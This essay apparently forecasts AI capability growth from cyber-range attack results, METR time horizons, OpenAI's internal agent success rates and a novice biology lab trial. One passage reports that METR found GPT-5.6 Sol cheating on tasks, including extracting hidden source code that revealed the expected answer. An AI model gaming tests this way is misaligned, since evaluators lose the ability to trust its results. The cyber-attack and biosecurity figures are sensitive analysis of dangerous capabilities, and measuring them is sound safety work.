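Extrapolating the average score would have predicted the first complete attacks much too late. The leading average rose by five steps between November 2025 and February 2026, and at that pace it would have reached 32 around the end of 2026. The first complete attacks came in April, because some runs complete every step while the average is still well below 32. The table would have been a better guide, since it implies that a model averaging 16 steps might already finish about one run in five.

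The real scores don't fit the simple model exactly. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and finished none of its ten runs, which would happen only about 9% of the time if its true completion rate were 21%. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps, and both finished fewer runs than the 46% in the table. Any one of these shortfalls could be chance, but all three are in the same direction, as one would expect if the later steps are harder than the early ones. The seven Mythos runs that fell short must have averaged about 18 steps, while the simple model predicts about 13.

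Results from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, are further evidence that the steps are not equally hard. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. If every step were equally hard, the two models should have continued to match. AISI cannot tell from the scores whether such stalls happen because a model lacks a particular hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

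The steps of a simulated attack probably aren't independent. What an agent learns early about the network may help it with several later steps, and an early misreading may cause several to fail. The agent can also keep retrying a step until it runs out of tokens, so "success per step" means success within a given token budget.

Suppose instead that 30 of the 32 steps never fail and two are hard. The share of attacks completed would again rise from 5% to 60% if success on each hard step rose from about 22% to 77%. The equal-steps model needs only a small improvement at every step to produce the same rise. A forecaster who suspects that a few hard steps are the limit should test them separately, because their success rates would rise visibly well before complete attacks became common. If the steps are equally hard, no single step would show much change.

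### What a score of zero shows

Before April 2026, every published completion rate on the range was zero, but zero completions in ten runs rules out only true completion rates above about 26%, at one-sided 95% confidence. A model with true completion rate p fails n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which for ten runs equals 5% when p is about 26%.

Opus 4.5 failed all 15 runs, but only five went to the full 100 million tokens, and five failures are consistent with a true success rate as high as 45% at that budget. Anterola and colleagues list the success rates of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex as "<0.05", a tighter bound than the evidence supports. Ruling out a rate above 5% would take 59 consecutive failures.

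An attacker who can retry unnoticed may need only a low completion rate, which a short test can easily miss. A model that completes 5% of its attacks will fail all ten runs of a ten-run test about 60% of the time. Twenty runs at about $85 each would cost an attacker only about $1,700.

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum safety threshold for applying stronger safeguards. A model would reach it once its completion rate on the range is distinguishable from zero, at a fixed budget of 100 million tokens and over a number of runs fixed in advance. They test this by checking whether the lower end of a confidence interval exceeds zero, which is meant to keep the decision from depending on one noisy result. The test doesn't prevent this, because with the interval they chose, a single success is enough to put the lower end above zero. For 1 success in 10 runs, the lower end is about 0.25%.

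A threshold that one success can trigger seems reasonable, since an agent is very unlikely to complete all 32 steps of an attack by luck without having much of the ability. The greater danger is that an agent capable of completing the attack fails in every run. More runs would help, as would reporting how many steps each agent completed. GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 both completed the attack in 0 of 10 runs, but GPT-4o typically stopped at the second step, while Opus 4.6 got halfway.

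### The effect of a larger budget

A score of zero also applies only up to the token budget at which the evaluators stopped. Anterola and colleagues, drawing on Folkerts's study, report gains of up to 59% on the range when the budget rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. Progress is roughly log-linear in tokens, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount.

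An AI model that averaged 10 steps with the smaller budget might therefore average 16 with the larger one. In the equal-steps model, that would raise the rate of complete attacks from about 6% to 21% without any change to the AI model. Budget does not explain GPT-4o's low score. AISI tested it with only 10 million tokens, but even a 59% gain would have raised its score only from 1.7 steps to 2.7.

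Shorter tasks show the same effect. AISI found that models solved around 8% of its narrow cyber tasks, which each test one skill, only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some of these tasks needed up to 50 million. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, produced with the security company Irregular, concludes that evaluators need large budgets to understand what recent models can do. Newer models gain the most from extra tokens, so a low fixed budget underestimates each new generation by more and makes progress look slower than it is.

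### How fast the trend has moved

AISI also uses the narrow tasks to estimate how fast cyber ability is growing. It assigns each task the time a human expert would need, based on timings for over a third of the tasks and experts' estimates for the rest. It then uses each model's successes and failures to estimate its time horizon, the length of task it can complete with 80% success. This was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date.

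In November 2025 this method gave a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026 the estimate, measured since late 2024, had fallen to 4.7 months. This raised the implied yearly growth in task length from a factor of 2.8 to almost 6. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI said in May that it could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

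Extrapolating from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025 shows how far these estimates could mislead. Reaching eight hours takes almost five doublings, which would happen around the end of 2028 on the first estimate and in August 2027 on the second. But in AISI's results of May 2026, Mythos Preview completed all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more, every time. This comparison somewhat overstates the surprise, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest cyber model of its day. Six tasks are also very few. Even if they were a random sample, completing all six would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 61% on tasks of that length.

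The February estimate depends little on any single model, since leaving out any one of them gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other estimates are similar. AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's tests of general software work, and The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found 5.7 months for cyber tasks since 2024. All three doubling times are well under a year, but they either describe the period before the jump or average over it.

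AISI can no longer measure the jump very well. Its longest narrow task takes an expert 12 hours, and it has to limit models to 2.5 million tokens per task because without the cap they fail too rarely for AISI to fit a curve and calculate a time horizon. Such a low cap keeps the models comparable with each other but understates what all of them can do.

### A harder range

The 32-step range also had little room left to measure progress. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 were nearly completing it, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI had meanwhile been building harder ranges, and on 1 December 2026 it published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which gives results for the hardest of them.

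Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has much stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the agent to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the range's security design. The agent's goal was administrative control of the research part of the network, and AISI gave it no further guidance.

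GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut its twelfth run short. GPT-6 Astra meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber capability, according to the company's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly mastered the 32-step range, never succeeded.

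GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168. Its fastest run took about five hours, which is the figure headlines reported. With a cap of 50 million tokens, more than half of the successful runs would have failed.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The people who made that prediction had designed the test and seen more results than almost anyone else, so other forecasters should probably put wide margins around their own dates.

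Results on separate challenges changed less abruptly between the same two generations. In September, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reported that GPT-6 Astra had solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems (38%), against 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Zero Energy, by contrast, the success rate rose from zero to 100% of completed runs. A large set of separate challenges can therefore show progress that a pass-or-fail range hides. This matters more for a range without a planted route, which has no fixed list of steps to count. Forecasters could watch the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones pass 11 and then 16 before any run finished, but failed attempts on Zero Energy give much less evidence of how close a model came.

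A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had planned, although they still had no login credentials. The Zero Energy result is therefore evidence of what these models can do once an intruder is partway in, but it is little evidence of whether they could have got in from outside. AISI plans to correct the error and test both starting positions.

### What the ranges leave out

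Neither range tests an agent against people who are trying to stop it. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them. AISI had also switched off one of Windows's built-in protections, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and had installed no security updates from September 2026 or later. The developers' usual safeguards against misuse were off as well. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, that the results don't show that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

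The simulations may also understate what models can do in real attacks. Haigh noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks unaided. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling". Better software around the model, a larger budget or a person steering it could improve the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Agents under test have also breached real systems, as in the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in that CSIS recounts.

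Defenders, who are missing from these simulations, could easily be the new limiting step. Suppose an agent always succeeds on an unwatched network, but a good security team stops nine in ten of its intrusions. Its overall success rate against that team is then 10%, and improving the skills that Zero Energy measures would not raise it. The agent would have to get better at avoiding or outpacing the defenders. In April AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, but until it publishes results from them, there will be no comparable public series for that step. But a 10% success rate may already be enough for attackers who can try hundreds of companies, and many companies have no such team.

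The date also depends on who can get a model without safeguards. AISI tested these models with their safeguards off, which the public can often do with an open-weight model but not with a closed one. On the 32-step range, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 was also cheaper, at an estimated $46 for a full-length run. If that lag held, an open-weight model would first complete the attack in about November 2026, seven months after the first complete attack in April. AISI cautions that the past lag doesn't show whether open-weight models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Haigh expects open models to reach abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

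## Tracking reliability over long tasks

A cyber range shows whether an agent can finish a particular attack. For other workflows, a forecaster needs to know how quickly a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this, and many forecasts of AI progress use it.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR gives each model a suite of tasks, mostly in software, that take people from a few seconds to about 30 hours. Lee reports that, to time the tasks, METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to do them. A task's length is the average time of the people who succeeded, according to *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong. If nobody succeeded, METR uses an estimate.

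METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the model's success rate, with task length on a logarithmic scale. The curve can be written as

success = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^b),

where t is the task's length, T₅₀ is the 50% horizon and b controls how steeply success falls. When t equals T₅₀, success is 50% for any value of b. The 80% horizon is the length at which (t/T₅₀)^b equals 0.25, so a gentle slope puts it far below the 50% horizon.

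In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) explains that a five-hour horizon means a model can replace five hours of human labour at a given success rate. It does not mean that the model can work alone for five hours, and models usually finish much faster than people do.

### The record so far

METR published its latest update on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Kinniment and colleagues added the open-ended tasks described earlier, along with tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. In one test, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The update covers only public models, so it may lag behind developers' internal models.

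The earlier record shows the pace more clearly. The figures in this table up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), a January revision of the measure, and the last row comes from Lee.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
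| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The intervals are widest for the newest models because few tasks are too hard for them. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, then about 14.5 hours, to 8 or 20. The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. In January, METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

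METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double depends heavily on the starting year. The doubling time was 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024, which imply growth by a factor of about 3.6, 7 and 17 a year, respectively. A doubling time is therefore hard to interpret without the dates it covers.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. The January revision enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. Although the models hadn't changed, this lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days.

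Errors in the human timings affect the trend less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler varied the assumptions about these timings and found that doubling times never changed by more than 10%, while an error as large as the typical difference between people could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, for example, every model's horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same. A factor of 2.3 is more than one doubling, so an error of that size could still shift the forecast date for a particular horizon by more than one doubling time.

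The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its best programmers. If it did, their fast times would make those tasks look too short. The estimated horizons of the newest models would then be too low, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research institute Epoch AI compiles by combining many benchmark results into one score, also offers an indirect way to estimate how fast horizons are growing for models that METR's suite can no longer measure. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* describes a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives the index's growth as 14 points a year by Epoch's estimate and 16.4 on OpenAI's internal version. By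 that rule, horizons would double every 4.3 or 3.7 months, close to the four months usually quoted for METR's chart. But the rule comes from models that METR had already measured, and nobody knows whether it holds for stronger ones.

### A constant failure rate

Forecasters can learn little from the 50% horizon about an actor who needs to succeed nearly every time. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes this complaint about METR's chart and adds that there are no data at 95% or 99% success. Forecasters therefore have to infer those horizons from a model of how failures happen.

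The simplest assumption is that an AI system is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If it has a 50% chance of getting through a task of length T₅₀, it has a 25% chance of getting through one twice as long. In general,

success = 0.5^(t/T₅₀).

Setting success to 0.8 and solving for t gives t/T₅₀ = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32. For 99% success, the ratio is ln 0.99 / ln 0.5 = 0.0145. A model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% horizon of just over three hours and a 99% horizon of less than nine minutes.

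With a constant failure rate, Claude Opus 4.5's original 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, or 0.32 times as long. The Decoder reported an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, or 0.09 times as long as the 50% horizon. Noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because even the low end of METR's confidence interval for the 50% horizon (1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes) would give a ratio of only 0.25. This check is rough because both horizons come from the same data and would tend to move together.

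One likely reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 20 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half, with a constant failure rate on each. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about 3 hours 14 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 41 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon falls to 0.21, even though the constant-rate model is exactly right for each kind of task. More variation between tasks could lower the ratio further.

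Some failures may also be unrelated to task length. A model may misread the instructions, lack a tool it needs, or be scored by a faulty program. If it failed 16% of tasks for such reasons and had a constant failure rate on the rest, the ratio would be 0.09, almost exactly the figure for Opus 4.5.

METR's curve-fitting may explain a little of the shortfall against the constant-failure model. In a March note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) suggests that 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, and that an increase of up to 50% is hard to rule out. A 50% increase would raise Opus 4.5's 80% horizon to about 40 minutes, still less than half of what the constant-failure model predicts.

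These explanations give very different forecasts at high success rates. For Opus 4.5, the constant-failure model gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes. METR's logistic curve, with b set to 0.585 to match the two published horizons, gives about seven seconds. If 16% of tasks fail regardless of length, there is no 99% horizon. None of these results is a measurement, so a forecaster who needs the 99% horizon should ask for many repeated runs on short tasks rather than calculate it from the 50% horizon.

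The ratio can also change between models. Marcus puts the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours, and Naam puts its 80% horizon at four hours, which gives a ratio of 0.25, much closer to 0.32. The model may be more consistent, or the suite may have had too few long tasks to show how high its 50% horizon was.

### When retries make up for unreliability

A model that succeeds 20% of the time has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, by the earlier formula for repeated tries. Under the constant-failure model, the success rate falls to 20% on tasks 2.3 times as long as the 50% horizon. With ten attempts and no penalty for failure, an actor using a model with a five-hour horizon could expect to complete most tasks of eleven or twelve hours.

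The attempts may not be independent, though. If the model always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others, ten tries are no better than one. The low 80% horizon of Opus 4.5 suggests that success rates vary widely between tasks, and therefore that the 89% figure overstates the attacker's chance of success. Evaluators can settle this by running each task many times and publishing its success rate.

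The actor also has to recognise the successful attempt. In a cyber operation this may be obvious, because the intruder either has access or does not. But if a step produces ten plausible plans and only two would work, a novice may be unable to tell which ones. An expert might be able to tell quickly, so retries with the same model can help an expert more than a novice.

Retries also help less when a failure can end the attempt, because the failure alerts a defender, uses up something scarce or cannot be undone. If the model succeeds with probability s on each try and each failure ends the attempt with probability d, the chance of success with unlimited tries is s / (s + (1 − s)d). The table gives the chance of success within ten tries.

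| Success per try | Failures never end the attempt | One failure in ten does | Half of failures do | Every failure does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 69% | 33% | 20% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| 80% | nearly 100% | 98% | 89% | 80% |

If an actor can retry without consequence, raising the success rate per try from 20% to 80% hardly changes the outcome, because the actor was already likely to succeed eventually. If the first failure is final, the same improvement quadruples the actor's chances. The 50% horizon, or one set at an even lower success rate, is therefore more useful for forecasting steps that an actor can repeat unnoticed. For steps that allow only one attempt, the 80% horizon is a better guide, though 80% may still be too low a threshold.

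METR's tasks are a poor match for steps of the second sort. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work: very few punish mistakes, none involves working with or against other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. His objection is a good one for any step where an opponent is watching and a mistake is costly. He also concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace workers or threaten humanity. That seems too strong, since a steady rise on a fixed set of tasks is still some evidence.

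### Success rates in actual use

OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work are the best public evidence on how reliable agents are outside benchmarks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), the estimated share of two- to four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, while the share for four- to eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, as described earlier.

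The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. The extremes given earlier were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for the software that runs finished models. Other tasks fall in between. OpenAI reports 35% for launching training runs. TechRadar reports 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The Russian report has 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models train and take tests.

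These numbers have limitations that benchmarks don't. OpenAI's September edition, *Research acceleration* (2026), used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* notes that OpenAI also warns that staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved. The figures understate progress if staff began delegating harder work, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

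OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks in the six months covered by the September edition needed at least one human intervention. An expert who notices when an agent has gone wrong can therefore complete long tasks that the agent could not finish alone, but a novice may not know when to step in. The success rate for agents working alone is closer to what a novice could achieve with them, and it will understate what an expert can do.

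OpenAI's figures also allow a rough estimate of how the horizons changed. If we treat the two groups of tasks as three and six hours long and fit METR's type of curve to each month's two success rates, the 50% horizon rises from about 54 minutes in March to 2 hours 21 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. Agents improved more on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve and limited the rise in the 80% horizon.

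Each month's curve is fitted to only two points, and both 80% values lie far below the range of task lengths used. Still, the calculation shows how the same data can support claims of either rapid or slow progress, depending on the success rate. Witkin notes that the 50% and 80% horizons have improved at similar rates on METR's benchmark. A forecaster should not assume that this holds in real work.

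### Do benchmarks overstate real ability?

Naam, a technology writer, argues that they do by a wide margin. He calculates 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI from data the companies have published about their own staff. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

Naam compares these with the 80% horizons predicted from the capability index and METR's chart. The predictions are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid progress, was more than 100 times too high. Like Lee, he blames the benchmarks' reliance on tasks that are easy to check. He also finds the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

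Much of the gap probably comes from measuring human time in two different ways. METR's task lengths are based on how long generally skilled programmers take, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers are specialists working on their own projects. If a task that METR would call five hours long takes them half an hour, a model could have a much shorter horizon at OpenAI without being any less capable. Dividing the gaps of 33 and 41 by the full factor of ten leaves 3.3 and 4.1, or about two doublings. At one doubling every four months, benchmarks would be seven or eight months ahead of real work.

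The claim that the gap is growing is harder to answer, and more important if true. But it relies on the 80% horizon, and the calculation from OpenAI's figures suggests that the 50% horizon may have been growing almost as fast as METR's. Five months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, is not enough to show which pace will last. Google has published figures for only one period, so they can't be used to measure growth.

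Naam's evidence is a strong reason to expect models to do worse on open-ended work than their benchmark horizons suggest. It is weaker evidence about steps where success is easy to check, and the complete attacks on AISI's 32-step range show that models can finish a long chain of such steps. A forecaster could reasonably use benchmark horizons for the checkable steps of a workflow and apply Naam's discount to the steps that depend on judgment. The limiting step will then often be one that depends on judgment.

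### Ceilings and cheating

METR's suite is also running out of hard tasks. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described even the enlarged January version as nearly saturated. Building longer tasks is expensive, since paying one programmer for a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do one. METR also warns on its running results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that it may publish results for some models late or skip them, so a flat stretch on the chart can reflect missing measurements.

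The clearest sign of trouble came in June 2026, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test or breaks the task's rules instead of solving the problem. In one task, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

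| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is a year and a half of progress. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work, because excluding the cheating left no data for several of the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement.

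Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates a model's ability, since a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. For most purposes, counting it as success overestimates that ability, because a model can find the answer key for a ten-hour task without being able to do ten hours of work. If the workflow consists of getting around restrictions, cheating is evidence of a relevant skill, but the length of the task the model avoided doesn't measure that skill.

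METR relied instead on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research. That was a sensible judgment, but using the trend to interpret a model's results makes it harder to detect a change in the trend. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

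Forecasters can get more use out of the existing tasks by tracking the 80% horizon, as Marcus's comments on Mythos Preview imply. The model's 50% horizon was close to the length of the suite's longest tasks, but its 80% horizon was four hours, well within the range METR could measure. Tracking the 80% horizon does not solve the problem of cheating, and it will stop working once that horizon also reaches the longest tasks.

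## Tracking physical and hands-on steps

AISI's cyber ranges and METR's time horizons can provide a new measurement within weeks of a model's release because the tasks are done on a computer. There is no comparable series of measurements for laboratory steps. The public evidence is one large trial of novices doing laboratory work, a growing number of written tests about such work, and some demonstrations of AI models directing robots.

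### Three kinds of barrier

A person attempting a biological workflow may lack information, skill or equipment. The informational barrier is not knowing what to do, in what order, or what a result means. The tacit barrier is being unable to do a step despite knowing what to do, because the skill comes only with practice. Second Thoughts' *Tacit Knowledge* compares laboratory biology to plumbing or surgery, which people learn by watching someone experienced and then failing many times themselves. The physical barrier is lacking the space, instruments, supplies or time the work requires.

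These barriers are easy to confuse. A novice's experiment may fail because she followed bad instructions, followed good ones clumsily, or used a faulty instrument, and the failure may look the same in each case. A forecaster needs to know the cause, since a better chatbot mainly helps with bad instructions.

Tests cover the informational barrier best because evaluators can write questions about it with known answers. Time is a bigger obstacle to bench trials than cost. One organiser of the novice trial, writing for METR (2026), gives its cost as $1.9 million, which is between the estimated costs of two leading written benchmarks ($0.4 million and $2.9 million). But the trial took four people more than a year, and companies released four new leading models while it was running, whereas evaluators can rerun a written benchmark on every new model.

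### The novice trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial that CSIS contrasted with written protocols. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks the participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory, with safety training but no technical instruction, on five tasks modelled on a hazardous workflow. The main measure was the share who completed all three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

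| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| The same task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 |
| Success at a typical task, estimated afterwards from all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The first row represents four people against five. Only the third row shows a statistically significant difference, and it excludes participants who dropped out or missed too many sessions. The last row comes from a statistical model that the researchers fitted after seeing the results. The model pools the five tasks and gives an 85.5% probability that AI access helped at least a little.

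Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the basic-skills exercise into 22 smaller steps. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of these steps, and it completed the easiest core task about six days sooner.

The trial's results make a very large effect unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models. If AI had made them five times as likely to succeed at a typical task, the estimated effect would almost certainly have been higher. But the trial could have missed a smaller effect that still matters. The planners had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group would finish all three core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

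Even the central estimate might imply a large gain over a whole workflow. If AI made each of five independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it would multiply the chance of completing all five by more than five. The first row shows no gain across the three core tasks, but too few people finished them to tell whether gains compound this way.

The trial also left out most of the physical obstacles a novice would face. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, so the results don't show whether a novice could have obtained them. Participants did the tasks separately rather than as one workflow, and could not ask anyone for help. Hong and colleagues therefore caution against concluding that participants could have set up a laboratory or completed a whole project alone.

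How people used the models matters too. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. People who used the models more did no better on the easiest core task. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to spot a wrong answer or ask a good follow-up question, so the results may not carry over to more experienced users.

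Most of the models were also at least a year and a half old by the end of 2026, so the trial can't show what newer models would do. Participants began with systems such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end. The trial turned off the companies' safety classifiers, so refusals are unlikely to explain much of the result.

### Bad plans and unskilled hands

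The transcript study mentioned earlier gives a better idea of which barrier stopped people. In one core task, participants had to choose the right components from a supplied list before starting the hands-on work. They could make this choice entirely on a computer. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials. Hong and colleagues counted 56 of these as having chosen correctly, but only 12 completed the task. On those figures, nearly four in five people with a good plan failed at the hands-on work.

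Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that many of the 56 had requested several components and then used the wrong ones. Only 33 people used the right components in their final attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. Of these 29 people with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded at the bench.

This splits the task into two steps. About 48% of the people who requested materials had a workable plan, and 41% of those succeeded at the bench, which gives 20% overall. If better advice had given all 60 a workable plan and the 41% success rate had stayed the same, about 25 would have succeeded. If the plans had stayed the same but everyone had perfect bench skills, 29 would have succeeded. For this task, bad advice and lack of skill were about equally important.

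The 41% rate is probably too high for the people who had the wrong plan, because those who worked out the right one may also have been more careful at the bench. This is another example of the correlated steps problem. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore treat 41% as an upper bound.

They found that 2026 models give better advice and cope better with poorly written questions, which suggests that the first of the two steps has become easier. They did not measure the second step again, and as of late 2026 no public trial appears to have tested novices in the lab again with newer models.

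The difficulty of the easiest core task was supposed to come from sterile technique and judging samples by eye, tacit skills that people traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group completed the task, far more than the planners had expected. The other two core tasks were harder for novices than expected. "Tacit knowledge" is therefore too broad a category to forecast as a single step.

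### Tests on paper since the trial

Models overtook specialists on written questions some time ago. In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) cite a test of laboratory troubleshooting on which the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists scored 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. They also cite the study by Zhang and colleagues, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks. That ratio is far above the 1.42 estimated for a typical task in the bench trial, although Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such different studies directly.

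Newer tests require models to make decisions, and models do much worse on them. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) has 20 tasks built from real laboratory records. In each task, an AI agent sees what the scientists knew at some point in a project and must choose the next step. Graders compare its answer with what the laboratory decided, using 20 to 22 criteria per task. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but seldom chose the right next one.

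In the same study, a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that the agent had the relevant knowledge. An experienced biologist could easily supply such hints, so the score may understate what an expert can get from these agents. The test has only 20 tasks, each agent tried each task once, and the company that built the test, Gamow Labs, published the results itself.

Two other tests from late 2026 found similar weaknesses. *TwinLab-Bench* (2026) has agents design experiments in simulations of real laboratories, based mostly on real data. The strongest model averaged below 50 out of 100. Opus 5.5's most common experimental error was accepting an explanation without running a test that could distinguish it from the alternatives. *LabCompiler* (2026) tests whether systems can diagnose and repair faulty written protocols. Its own system identified the type of error 66.9% of the time but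 scored only 46.9 out of 100 for the repairs, slightly better than the best general model working alone.

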